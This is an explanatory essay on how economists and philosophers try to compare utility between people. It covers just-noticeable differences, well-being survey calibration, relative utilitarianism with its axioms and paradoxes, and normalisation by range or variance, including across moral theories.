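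Bosmans and colleagues leave the choice of reference prices open. They suggest choosing a range of reasonable prices and trusting only the comparisons that come out the same across the whole range. In the tax example, a planner who adds money metrics could not rank the two reforms if the range included both (2, 1) and (1, 2).

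## Can perception, behaviour or a rating scale supply the unit?

Pounds make a poor common unit because some people can spare them more easily than others. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest improvement a person can notice. He wrote that "just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". If a change raises Ann's pleasure by ten barely noticeable steps and lowers Ben's by two, it does more good than harm on Edgeworth's view.

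### Counting noticeable differences

Psychologists measure the smallest difference in weight a person can detect by adding to one of two equal weights until the person picks out the heavier one 75% of the time. The amount added is the just-noticeable difference, or jnd. Preferences have thresholds too. Duncan Luce pointed out in 1956 that a coffee drinker can't taste the difference made by one grain of sugar, and so has no preference between cups that differ by one grain. But the same person may strongly prefer a spoonful to none.

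Luce described such preferences with a utility function u and a threshold δ. The person prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) is greater than δ. If Ben multiplies his utilities by ten, his threshold also becomes ten times larger, so the number of thresholds between any two options stays the same. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction leaves out this information about real choices, because it assumes that people can rank any two gambles, however similar, and so has no threshold.

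Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, use this information to derive a sum of utilities. They assume that society also has a threshold and add one axiom, Consistency. Under this axiom, if two allocations differ only in what Ann gets, society prefers one to the other exactly when Ann does, so it is indifferent when she can't tell them apart.

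Suppose we gradually improve Ann's bundle and leave Ben's alone. Society has to start noticing at the same point as Ann, so a gain of one jnd for her must raise social utility by exactly society's own threshold. The same is true of Ben, wherever the two of them start. One jnd up for Ann and one down for Ben therefore cancel out, and only the total number of jnds matters. If society's threshold is 1, then for allocations that are whole numbers of jnds apart,

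social utility = (Ann's utility) / δ_Ann + (Ben's utility) / δ_Ben + a constant.

Each person's weight is one divided by their threshold. For example, suppose a parking space by the door of a shop saves a walk of 1,000 metres, and we measure utility in metres saved. Ann, who is disabled, notices every 100 metres, while Ben notices only every 500, so saving her 100 metres counts as much as saving him 500. The space is worth 10 jnds to Ann and 2 to Ben, so Ann should have it.

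Ng had derived the same weights in 1975, but his axiom allowed society to take a cent from Ben if he wouldn't notice losing it and Ann would notice receiving it. Argenziano and Gilboa think this feels like deception. A stronger axiom that always sided with the only person who noticed a change would produce cycles, because many people could each give up an unnoticeable cent to make one person rich, and the person who benefits could keep changing. The Consistency axiom avoids both problems because it applies only when everyone else's bundle stays exactly the same.

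They also argue that jnds support progressive taxation, since a starving person notices what an extra dollar buys and someone who consumes $500 worth of goods a day doesn't. But the result depends on how we measure the threshold. Anyone offered a written choice between $500 and $501 will pick $501 every time, so choices of that kind would show almost no threshold. The 75% criterion is also a convention. If a 90% criterion doubled Ann's jnd and tripled Ben's, the exchange rate between their utilities would change.

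Even with perfect measurements, counting one person's just-noticeable difference (jnd) the same as another's is a moral assumption. Argenziano and Gilboa call it "one person, one jnd" and accept that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Robbins's visitor could agree with every measurement and still insist that one jnd for a member of his caste was worth ten for a member of another.

### Should a more sensitive person count for more?

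Argenziano and Gilboa raise an objection of their own. If a connoisseur and a layperson are sharing a fine wine and an ordinary one, the connoisseur gets the fine wine because the connoisseur notices more differences between the two. This seems unfair, especially if the connoisseur acquired a refined palate by being rich enough to drink good wine.

They reply that the layperson can learn. Suppose there are two fine bottles each year. Ann, the connoisseur, gets 6 jnds from her first bottle of the year and 2 from her second. Ben gets only 1 from a bottle this year, but if he has one now, he will get 6 from a bottle next year. If we consider only this year, we should give both bottles to Ann, for a total of 8 jnds instead of the 7 from sharing. Over two years, however, giving everything to Ann yields 16 jnds, while sharing yields 7 and then 12, a total of 19, so it is worth educating Ben.

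This works only if Ben can learn and has time to use what he learns. If an illness has permanently dulled his sense of taste, Ann gets both bottles every year. A utilitarian could accept that if Ann enjoyed the wine more, but a jnd measures only how finely she discriminates. She may be able to rank fifty wines and care little which she drinks, while Ben notices only a few gradations between an empty glass and a full one and longs for the full one. The jnd would then give more weight to Ann, though Ben cares more. The answer in the parking example seems right because the person who notices more there also suffers more.

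### Two gifts at once

Luce later looked for a unit in how people value receiving two things together, such as a cheque and a bill in the same post. In *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people* (2010), he gives receiving nothing a utility of 0 and shows that, under his assumptions, the utility of x and y together is

U(x and y) = U(x) + U(y) + d × U(x) × U(y),

where d is −1, 0 or 1, depending on the person.

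| d | Two gifts worth 0.5 each | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.75 | Always below 1 | No limit |
| 0 | 1.00 | No limit | No limit |
| 1 | 1.25 | No limit | Never as bad as −1 |

Choices between gambles show which type someone is. Suppose that sums of money received together add up, and that someone must choose between a coin toss for £160 or £50 and one for £140 or £70. Both are worth £105 on average. People with d = −1 prefer the second toss, whose payoffs are closer together; people with d = 1 prefer the first; and people with d = 0 are indifferent. Luce put himself in the cautious group (d = −1). When he informally polled audiences at three talks, most of the academics seemed cautious about money, a few liked risk, and hardly any were indifferent.

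He argues that comparison is possible whenever d isn't zero, because the equation then fails if the utilities are multiplied by ten. For a cautious person, two gifts worth 5 each after the multiplication would come to 5 + 5 − 25 = −15, when the answer should be 7.5. If d is zero, 5 + 5 = 10 is still correct, so nothing determines the unit.

But we can repair the equation for the cautious person by also changing d to −0.1, since 5 + 5 − 2.5 = 7.5. Luce's construction starts from this more general form and then rescales each person's utilities so that d becomes −1 or 1. This gives all cautious people the same upper limit on their gains, and all people who like risk the same lower limit on their losses. Comparing the two types therefore assumes that the most Ann could gain is exactly as large as the most Ben could lose, and nothing in their choices supports that.

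The rescaling also gives more weight to cautious people's gains. Suppose Ann would swap a coin toss for £100 or nothing for £38, and Ben would swap it for £48.75. If money simply adds up, their utilities for a gain of £x are 1 − e^(−0.01x) and 1 − e^(−0.001x). Luce counts two gains as equal when their utilities are equal, so £10 for Ann matches £100 for Ben. He suggests that the richer person would normally need the larger sum, which seems plausible, but two equally rich people could differ in the same way just because one dislikes risk more.

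Luce points out that gifts of equal value to the two types can have unequal values when combined. A gift worth 0.5 to a cautious Ann matches one worth 0.5 to a risk-loving Ben, but two such gifts together are worth 0.75 to her and 1.25 to him. He also suspects that a person's type varies with the activity, so someone could be cautious with money and adventurous on a mountain.

### Matching kinks

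According to Luce's summary, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed matching the kinks in people's utility functions, which are the points where the slope suddenly changes. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten makes his curve steeper but leaves the kinks at the same sums of money, so their positions depend on his preferences and not on the scale we chose.

Suppose Ann's utility curve for income has kinks at £10,000 and £30,000, and Ben's has kinks at £20,000 and £100,000. If we assign both of them 0 at the lower kink and 1 at the upper one, Ann's gain of £20,000 between the kinks counts as much as Ben's gain of £80,000. The kinks serve as fixed points, like melting ice and boiling water in the thermometer example. This assumes that everyone's curve has two kinks, and that they occur at the same two levels of well-being for everyone. Matching the upper kinks isn't very persuasive if Ann's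 is where she can stop worrying about rent and Ben's is where he can buy a yacht.

Nozick (1985), in *Interpersonal utility theory*, hoped to test such comparisons by "triangulation", and tentatively suggested bargaining theory and the utility of money as two reference points. If people's bargaining implied the same exchange rate between their utilities as their utility curves for money did, that would be some evidence of a common unit. But standard bargaining theory gives the same answer whatever units each person's utility is measured in, as it did for Alice and Bob's tokens. It therefore implies no exchange rate, and the test needs a theory in which bargainers compare utilities.

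### Agreement between two people

Narens and Luce show in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability* that two people could agree completely about which of them wants something more without having discovered how their utilities compare. Couples and close friends often agree about this, and their agreement is easily mistaken for such a discovery.

Suppose Ann thinks one of Ben's units is worth ten of hers, and Ben thinks one of hers is worth a tenth of his. If a concert is worth 30 to Ann and 4 to Ben, she compares 30 with 40, he compares 3 with 4, and both conclude that Ben wants it more. They will agree in every other case too. But they would also always agree if they had settled on a factor of two, and then both would conclude that Ann wants the concert more. More generally, Ann can apply any increasing function to Ben's utilities, and as long as he applies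 the inverse function to hers, they will never disagree.

Asking two people which combinations of outcomes would be best for them jointly does little to fix the unit. If each adds their own utility to their estimate of the other's, agreement about these combinations means that the conversion between their utilities must multiply by a positive number and add a constant, but the multiplier can be any positive number. Narens and Luce constructed a process by which two people adjust their estimates until they agree, and found that the result depended on the order of the people's experiences. They conjecture that this is true of most such processes.

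Narens and Luce propose a test with three people. If Ann and Ben have agreed on a factor of ten between their utilities, and Ben and Cara on a factor of two, then Ann and Cara should independently arrive at twenty. Narens and Luce expect this to fail, citing the common experience of introducing two friends who ought to get on and don't. That is weak evidence, since we may have misjudged what one of the friends likes. Passing the test wouldn't show that the comparisons are true either, because three people from the same culture might share a convention about whose wants count for more. Agreement is therefore a poor reason to think we have found true answers, though the argument leaves open whether there are any.

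### The same number for different lives

A survey that asks everyone to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 prevents anyone from answering 100, but it doesn't determine what the numbers mean to the people answering. A forum post called *shifts in subjective well being scales* describes someone who rates their life 8 out of 10, then has an experience that makes them realise how much better life could be. They now think of themselves as 8 out of 50, which would be 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, although their life hasn't become worse.

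People can also differ in how much of the scale they use. One person may give 2s and 9s freely, while another keeps every rating between 5 and 7. Researchers can try to detect these habits with calibration questions, in which everyone rates the same thing. If Ann and Ben rate the darkness of the same grey circle differently, the difference probably comes from how they use the scale.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, describe each person's habits with two numbers. A "shifter" shows how far their answers lie above or below the average person's, and a "stretcher" shows how widely they spread them. On a scale from 0 to 100, leaving out random errors,

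answer = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (common score − 60).

The common score is the average rating people would give if they all rated the same state, and 60 is roughly the point around which the researchers found that people's scales stretch. Suppose the average person rates two circles at 40 and 80, and Ben rates them at 58 and 78. His shifter is 8 and his stretcher is 0.5. If he rates his life at 70, his common score is 64. Ann uses the scale as the average person does, so when she rates her life at 66, her common score is also 66, which is higher than Ben's even though her rating is lower.

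### A test with 3,358 people

In 2022, Benjamin and colleagues surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The 3,358 respondents who remained after quality checks each answered 33 questions about their well-being and 18 calibration questions, using a slider that ran from "Lowest level possible" to "Highest level possible". In half of the calibration questions, which were visual, respondents rated the darkness of a circle, the curviness of a line or the size of a region on an invented continent. The other half were vignettes, short descriptions of imagined situations, such as having a better or worse memory.

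People who gave high ratings on the visual questions also tended to rate their own lives highly. The correlation was only 0.12, but there is no obvious reason why happy people would see the circles as darker. The correlation for the vignettes was 0.39, though some of that may have come from respondents filling in missing details from their own lives.

Scale use varied a lot. A shifter one standard deviation above average added about 8 points to every answer. 95% of stretchers were between 0.4 and 1.6, and people at the top of that range spread their answers four times as widely as people at the bottom. Characteristics such as age, income and religious attendance explained only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% of the variation in stretchers, so researchers can't correct for most of it by adjusting for such characteristics.

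As a check, the researchers asked people to rate their height on the slider and also give it in feet and inches. With perfect ratings and measurements, the standardised relationship between the two would be 1. It was 0.49 before the correction and 0.85 after. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Some of this improvement comes from allowing for random errors in people's answers, which would weaken the relationship even if everybody used the scale the same way.

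The correction made little difference to estimates of how life satisfaction varies with income, marriage or unemployment, but it changed several of the corresponding estimates for anxiety. Estimated inequality in well-being fell by more than half, though about four fifths of that reduction came from removing random errors and the rest from correcting for scale use.

The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) collects two expert reviews of this work. Caspar Kaiser thought the small effect on life satisfaction would be good news for the field if it held up in other countries and in more traditional surveys. Alberto Prati worried that a large survey may have room for only two or three calibration questions. A revised version of the study, with data from the Understanding America Study, was still in preparation.

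A planner who wants to compare Ann with Ben has a bigger problem, because one person's stretcher is hard to estimate precisely. Even with 18 questions, the typical error was 0.27, which is large given that the estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.38. Correcting Ben's answer means dividing by his stretcher, so a small error can change the result greatly. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise against correcting individuals' answers, and use the method to estimate averages and other statistics for groups.

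The correction also leaves open whether each step on the scale represents the same change in well-being. If going from 3 to 4 is a bigger improvement than going from 8 to 9, adding up ratings gives the wrong total, even when everyone uses the numbers in the same way. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) tested how much this matters by replicating more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. Experiments suggested that people depart only mildly from equal steps. Departures of that size rarely changed whether something appeared good or bad for well-being, but they made the relative sizes of different effects unreliable, and a planner needs those to choose between reducing unemployment and reducing noise.

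### Equal answers and equal feelings

Calibration shows which numbers Ann and Ben use for the same circle, but not whether they feel equally happy when they give the same number for their lives. Suppose all of Ben's feelings are ten times as intense as Ann's, but both call an ordinary day 60 and a wonderful one 90. They could give identical answers to every calibration question, and the correction would treat their feelings as equal.

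Rating a vignette is closer to rating well-being than rating a circle is, but this makes it harder to be sure that everyone is rating the same thing. If Ann and Ben both imagine often forgetting people's names, Ben may find it more distressing because his job depends on remembering them. His lower rating could then reflect that forgetting names really would be worse for him. Kaiser describes this as a trade-off, because people are more likely to perceive a circle in the same way as one another, but more likely to rate a vignette in the way they rate their own lives.

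Benjamin and colleagues avoid calling their common score "true" well-being. They say that comparing the welfare of groups requires a common scale, but that researchers must also assume that the question measures the kind of utility they care about and that the scores are spaced so that they can be added up.

The method also assumes that people use the scale in the same way for circles and for their lives. That is reasonable in an anonymous survey, but not if the answers decide who gets what. Ben could rate the circles honestly and exaggerate about his life, and the correction could not detect it.

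Ben could even inflate his common score while rating his life honestly. If a planner corrects each person's answers separately, and Ben rates the two circles at 55 and 65 instead of 58 and 78, his estimated stretcher falls from 0.5 to 0.25. His honest life rating of 70 then becomes a common score of 100 instead of 64, and any difference he reports between two options counts twice as much. If the planner applied one correction to a whole group, one person's circle ratings would hardly matter, but the residents of a town applying for money could all do the same. It would be hard to accuse any of them of lying, because there is no correct number for how dark a grey circle is.

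## What follows if everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1?

A survey leaves people to decide for themselves what the two ends of a rating scale mean. A planner who knows people's preferences between gambles can fix the ends by a rule instead, giving each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. Every option then gets

rescaled utility = (u − min) / (max − min),

where u is the person's utility for that option, and min and max are the lowest and highest utilities they give to any option. If Ben multiplies all his utilities by ten, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold, and if he adds a constant, the subtractions remove it. Only his preferences affect the result. Relative utilitarianism adds up the rescaled utilities and picks the option with the largest sum.

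With only two options, adding up the utilities amounts to a majority vote, since everyone with a preference gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other. With three or more, the sum also reflects how strong people's preferences are, because they can place an option anywhere between their best and their worst.

### An option nobody would choose

Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing between A, B, C and D when someone proposes a fifth option, E. Ann puts E as far below B as B is below A. Ben likes E as much as C, his worst option, so his numbers stay the same.

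| Option | Ben | Ann before E | Sum before E | Ann after E | Sum after E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| E | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Adding E to the list changes the winner from A to D. Ann's preference for A over D used to cover her whole scale, but it covers only half now that the scale has to include E. Neither Ann nor Ben has changed their mind about A, B, C or D, and neither would pick E, which is Ann's worst option and no better than any other option for Ben.

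D can win even if E is much less bad than that. Ben's preference for D over A covers 0.9 of his scale, so D wins once Ann's preference for A over D covers less than 0.9 of hers. This happens when, for Ann, E is more than a ninth as far below B as B is below A. Ben therefore has a reason to add options that Ann dreads to the agenda, even if everyone reports their preferences honestly.

In 1951, Arrow called the sum of 0 to 1 utilities "extremely unsatisfactory" because options that are worse for everyone can affect it, according to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026).

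### Which options should set the scale?

Arrow's independence condition rules out what happened to Ann and Ben, because it makes the ranking of A and D depend only on how people rank A and D. Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that the condition combines two requirements. The planner must ignore people's preferences about options that are not on the menu, and must keep the ranking of the remaining options the same when others are taken off the menu. They call the second requirement menu independence.

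If each person's scale covers only the options on the menu, adding E changes the choice from A to D, which violates menu independence. A planner can avoid this by making the scale cover every possible option, available or not. D then wins whether or not anyone proposes E. But the choice between A and D now depends on how much Ann dislikes an option that isn't available.

Peitler and Schlag think such information can be relevant, and borrow an example about five kindergarten children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only x and y, relative utilitarianism favors x, because its utilities add up to 4 and those of y add up to 1. If the scale also covers outcomes in which one of the other children dies, an extra toy takes up a tiny part of each child's scale, and y wins easily.

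They also prove that each version of the rule follows from a weaker form of the requirement it violates. For the menu version, the planner may ignore an option's removal only if each person likes that option exactly as much as some gamble over the remaining ones. E doesn't qualify, because Ann considers it worse than any gamble over A, B, C and D.

In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens defend using other options by citing a later passage in Arrow's own book. Arrow wrote there that comparing the strength of two people's preferences requires looking at other alternatives, so independence must be dropped. Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's conditions, chiefly by no longer requiring society to ignore changes in the intensity of preferences, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weaker conditions.

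They assume that the list of options already includes everyone's best and worst possible alternatives, so adding an option like E can't change anyone's scale. But someone still has to decide which alternatives count as possible. Arrow's remark shows only that measuring intensity requires some third option, not that this option should be the worst thing that could happen to Ann.

### Why should everyone's range count equally?

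Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person's utilities get, so even if all utilities run from 0 to 1, a planner could multiply Ann's by three before adding them up. Several economists have looked for axioms that rule this out.

In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) imagine observing a planner's choices for many different combinations of people's preferences. If Ann and Ben each have some chance of getting their best option and otherwise get their worst, the choices reveal how many percentage points of Ben's chance the planner would give up to raise Ann's by one. This number is the exchange rate between them. Börgers and Choo use three axioms in addition to Harsanyi's premise about unanimity.

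Separability requires that the exchange rate between Ann's and Ben's utilities depend only on those two people's preferences. The planner can't give Ann extra weight on the grounds that Cara and everyone else disagree with her, even to protect a minority. Each person's weight can still depend on what that person wants, so a planner who disapproves of Ben's taste could give him less weight.

Invariance rules out that possibility through options that add nothing new. Suppose Ben likes an option F exactly as much as A and B, while Ann places it at 0.3, between B at 0 and A at 1. For both of them, F is as good as a gamble with a 0.3 chance of A and a 0.7 chance of B. If Ann changes her mind and places F at 0.8, it is still equivalent for both of them to a gamble between A and B, but with different odds. Invariance requires the exchange rate to stay the same after such a change. Enough of these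 changes, one option at a time, can turn Ann's preferences into any others, so her weight can't depend on them.

Anonymity then requires the planner to treat people symmetrically, which makes all the weights equal. The proof needs at least three people, because separability would have no effect with only two. It also needs more than six times as many options as people. (Börgers and Choo remark that there are probably more possible income tax codes than American citizens.) The proof leaves out some combinations of preferences, such as those in which two people want exactly the same things. Börgers and Choo show what a planner who obeyed the axioms would choose, without arguing that a planner ought to obey them.

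Dhillon and Mertens do give a reason for their version of invariance. When Ann changes her mind about F, the combinations of utility the group can reach by gambling stay the same. If those combinations are all that matters for welfare, her change of mind shouldn't affect anyone's weight.

Other arguments assume the equality more directly. In 1998, Edi Karni considered arrangements that can give each person a different gamble. Suppose one arrangement is as good for Ann as an 80% chance of her best option and a 20% chance of her worst, and as good for Ben as a 30% chance of his best and a 70% chance of his worst. A second arrangement swaps the 80% and the 30% and changes nothing for anyone else. Karni requires an impartial observer to be indifferent between the two, because he assumes that two people are equally well off if they have the same chance of getting their best option and otherwise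 get their worst.

*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) adds one axiom to Harsanyi's premises in his original setting. Suppose Ann prefers p to q by 0.2 of her scale, Ben prefers q to p by 0.2 of his, and everyone else is indifferent. The axiom requires the planner to be indifferent too. If Ann's weight is w and Ben's is v, then 0.2w − 0.2v = 0, so w = v. The same argument works for any other two people, provided that people's preferences differ enough for such conflicts to arise.

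In *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (2000), Uzi Segal considers how to divide a stock of goods. His key axiom is that always giving everything to one person is as bad as always giving everything to any other. If having everything is worth 20 to Ann and 5 to Ben, and having nothing is worth 0 to both, then Ann's weight w and Ben's weight v must satisfy 20w = 5v. Each person's weight is therefore inversely proportional to the most utility they could get, which has the same effect as making everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1. But someone might well think it worse to give all the food to a person who can eat only one loaf than to a person who would enjoy all of it.

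Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure involves a judgement. It treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not", which they defend on ethical grounds, as Robbins did. Börgers and Choo's axioms look more modest, but their planner knows only people's preferences. If Ben's joys and miseries are ten times as intense as Ann's, the planner cannot take that into account. Anyone who thinks this difference should matter has to reject the framework, even if each axiom looks reasonable within it.

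### Leaving out dominated options

Gonczarowski and Segev keep the equal ranges but measure them differently. They first exclude every dominated option, meaning one for which some other option or gamble is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. Each person's scale then runs from their worst remaining option to their best.

In Ann and Ben's case, only A, D and gambles between them are undominated. Ann assigns 1 to A and 0 to D. For Ben, A is now the bottom of the scale, so he assigns 0 to A and 1 to D. The two options tie with a sum of 1 each. Adding E to the list doesn't break the tie, because E is dominated.

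Dominated options no longer affect the result, but other losing options still can. Suppose someone proposes G. Ann dislikes it as much as E, while Ben likes it slightly more than D and gives it 1.1 on his original scale. G is undominated because it is Ben's favourite. Ann's rescaled utilities for A, D and G are 1, 0.5 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 0.9 and 1. The sums are 1, 1.4 and 1, so adding G breaks the tie in favour of D, even though G itself loses.

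Gonczarowski and Segev derive their scale from six axioms about a number that measures how inefficient each option is:

- An option that is better for someone and worse for nobody has a lower number.
- The order in which we list the people makes no difference.
- A gamble's number is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities.
- Removing options doesn't change the differences between the remaining numbers, as long as everyone's best option and worst undominated option stay equally good.
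- Making several separate copies of the whole group and its choice leaves the differences unchanged.
- Some option has the number zero.

The average loss per person, compared with the option that has the largest sum of utilities, is the only measure that satisfies all six axioms, up to the choice of one unit for all situations. If the condition about removing options refers to each person's worst option overall instead of their worst undominated one, the axioms give the ranking of relative utilitarianism. The two rules therefore differ only in which option they put at the bottom of each person's scale.

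Because the losses are comparable between situations, Gonczarowski and Segev can assess procedures as well as single choices. A common procedure for allocating objects such as school places without money lets people pick their favourite remaining object in a random order. They prove that no other procedure that uses only people's rankings and gives them no reason to lie can reduce the worst-case loss by more than 28%.

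### Why computer scientists normalise

Computer scientists who study voting and fair division often assume that utilities are already on a common scale. Many of their papers assume that each person's utilities for all the items sum to 1, which isn't the same as having a lowest value of 0 and a highest value of 1. In 2019, Aziz collected the reasons for such assumptions in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*.

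Some reasons for normalising are matters of principle. It makes the result independent of the unit each person uses to measure utility. It also focuses on the share of their greatest possible happiness that people get, and gives everyone an equal say, much as one vote per person does. In some settings, the normalised numbers can also represent the probability that someone will like an item.

Another reason to use a common scale is that it stops people from winning by reporting enormous numbers, though they can still exaggerate within it. In the table without E, for example, Ben could turn A's victory into a tie by reporting 0 for A instead of 0.1.

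Aziz also gives a reason for normalising that he calls somewhat "self-serving", which is that without it researchers can hardly ever prove that a procedure achieves a decent fraction of the largest possible sum. But he shows that such proofs are useful even to people who refuse to compare utilities. If an outcome achieves at least 80% of the largest normalised sum, no other outcome can give everybody at least 1.25 times as much utility, and somebody more than that, because its sum would exceed the largest possible one. This remains true if we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, because his utility in both outcomes grows by the same factor. It does require a natural zero, such as getting nothing, because adding a constant to Ben's utilities would change the ratio between them.

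Aziz also mentions that maximising a normalised sum can leave someone worse off when there is more to divide. The extra goods change people's scales as well as what they can have, much as E changed Ann's scale.

### Hausman's argument

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that anyone who takes utility to be nothing but preference has to compare people's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not it seems fair. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Grilo, 2026) summarizes the argument, and Hausman has called the summary accurate.

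Suppose that Ann's and Ben's preferences each have a top and a bottom, and that we are comparing how far the world satisfies those preferences. At the bottom, neither person has any of what they want, so the two bottom levels match. Someone who says Ben's is lower must mean something else, such as how miserable he feels. The top levels also match, because neither person has anything left to want there. Two matched levels are enough to fix a common unit, as they were for the thermometers.

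Hausman supports this with a case in which someone's preferences change. Suppose Ann and Ben are each at the top of their own rankings, and Ann then comes to share Ben's preferences and is at the top of that ranking too. Her preferences are as fully satisfied as before, so on this view she is neither better nor worse off. Since she is now as well off as Ben, she must have been as well off as he was before the change.

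The scale he has in mind covers everything a person has ever conceived of, so it could include E even if nobody could bring E about. Oddly, if Ann and Ben lead equally pleasant lives but Ann can imagine much greater bliss, her life is further from the top of her scale, and she counts as worse off. Someone with modest wants who has very little can therefore be at the top of their scale and count as much better off than someone in a palace whose wants are extravagant.

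Hausman rejects the verdict that the person in the palace needs help, and others like it. He also thinks that morality requires comparisons between people, so we should stop identifying welfare with the satisfaction of preferences. Defenders of the preference theory of welfare have usually treated the same cases as objections to the 0 to 1 scale. Hausman thinks the scale follows from their theory, so the cases show that the theory is wrong.

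Weintraub replied to this argument the following year in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. She denies that Hausman has shown the 0 to 1 scale to be the only possible one. She also argues that requiring a theory of welfare to allow ethically acceptable comparisons could undermine other plausible theories.

Hausman's argument is strongest as a claim about proportions. It is hard to see how two people who both have everything they want could differ in how fully their preferences are satisfied. But a planner who adds up utilities also needs to know how much each proportion matters. Someone could agree that Ann and Ben have both gone from having none of what they want to all of it, and still think that more was at stake for Ben. Hausman would regard this as conceding his point, because it appeals to something other than preference.

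### Trees and stars

The argument also works only if each person's utility has a maximum and a minimum. Suppose each extra tree adds the same amount to Ann's utility, without limit. She has no best option, so the formula has no maximum to use. One tree is worth a millionth of her scale if the planner considers at most a million trees, but only a billionth if the planner considers up to a billion. Ann's influence over whether to cut down the tree outside her house therefore depends on the largest number of trees the planner considers.

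One reply is that nobody reasonable has preferences like Ann's, since she would prefer playing Bernoulli's coin game with trees as prizes to receiving any definite number of trees, however large. But a very high limit on utility causes nearly the same trouble as no limit.

Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 can also go wrong when someone cares about something that nobody can affect. Suppose Ann and Ben both want Harsanyi's spare concert ticket, but Ann also wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd, and she cares about this 99 times as much as about the ticket. Her utility is 0 if the number is even and she gets no ticket, and 1 if the number is odd and she gets the ticket, so the ticket adds only 0.01. If Ben cares only about the ticket, it adds 1 to his utility, so he gets it. If Ann didn't care about the stars, they would tie.

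A defender could say that this is correct, because the ticket would satisfy only a small part of what Ann wants. But neither she nor Ben can change the number of stars, so they might always make the same choices, and Ben would still win every dispute.

The planner could leave out whatever nobody can affect. Ann would then regain her influence, but the scale would cover only the available options, so adding E could again change whether A or D is chosen. These problems arise because a range depends on only two options, the best and the worst. That is one reason to consider measures such as variance, which depend on all the options.

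## Is spread a better measure of a utility function's size than range?

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare range with variance and several other measures of a utility function's size. Each of their methods picks a statistic of a utility function and rescales people's utilities until that statistic is the same for everyone:

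rescaled utility = u / (size of u).

We don't need to subtract the minimum, because adding a constant to one person's numbers never changes which option has the largest sum. If m is a person's mean utility over the options, the candidates for size are:

- range: max − min
- maximum minus mean: max − m
- mean minus minimum: m − min
- standard deviation: the square root of the variance, which is the average of (u − m)²
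- mean absolute difference: the average of |u(x) − u(y)| when we draw x and y at random
- mean absolute deviation from the median: the average of |u − median|

Sen mentioned mean minus minimum in 1970, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli later mentioned maximum minus mean. Both wanted to show that the 0 to 1 scale was one arbitrary choice among several, and neither recommended his own alternative. Sen's version gives the worst option 0 and makes all the utilities sum to 1, so it matches the scaling used by the computer scientists whose reasons Aziz collected, provided everyone's worst option is worth 0.

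Before anyone proposed E, Ann gave 1 to A and C and 0 to B and D, while Ben gave 0.1 to A and B, 0 to C and 1 to D. If the four options count equally, the measures give these results:

| Measure of size | Ann's size | Ben's size | Sum for A | Sum for D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | A |
| Maximum minus mean | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.14 | 1.43 | A |
| Mean minus minimum | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.33 | 3.33 | D |
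| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.406 | 2.25 | 2.46 | D |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.5 | 0.375 | 2.27 | 2.67 | D |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.40 | 4.00 | D |

Ann prefers A to D by 1, and Ben prefers D to A by 0.9. Each person's utilities are divided by their size, so D wins whenever Ben's size is less than nine tenths of Ann's. Ben's utilities are less spread out than Ann's because three of his four options lie close together at the bottom. Measuring size by spread therefore divides his utilities by a smaller number than hers, which gives them more weight.

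### Moral theories in place of people

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply these methods mainly to moral theories. Someone who doesn't know which theory is true can treat each one as a voter, weighted by their credence in it (how probable they think it is). A theory that ranks options and gambles according to von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions has a utility function whose unit is as arbitrary as Ann's. Adding up the theories' utilities, weighted by credence, therefore requires an exchange rate between their units, which the theories don't include.

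An apparent point of agreement between two theories may not give us a common unit either, as *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) shows with utilitarianism, which adds up well-being, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. Both hold that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one, so we might use one life saved as the unit. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. Saving a 16-year-old is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. Saving a 64-year-old is still worth 9 to the utilitarian, but √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units if we save the 16-year-old and about 17 if we save the 64-year-old.

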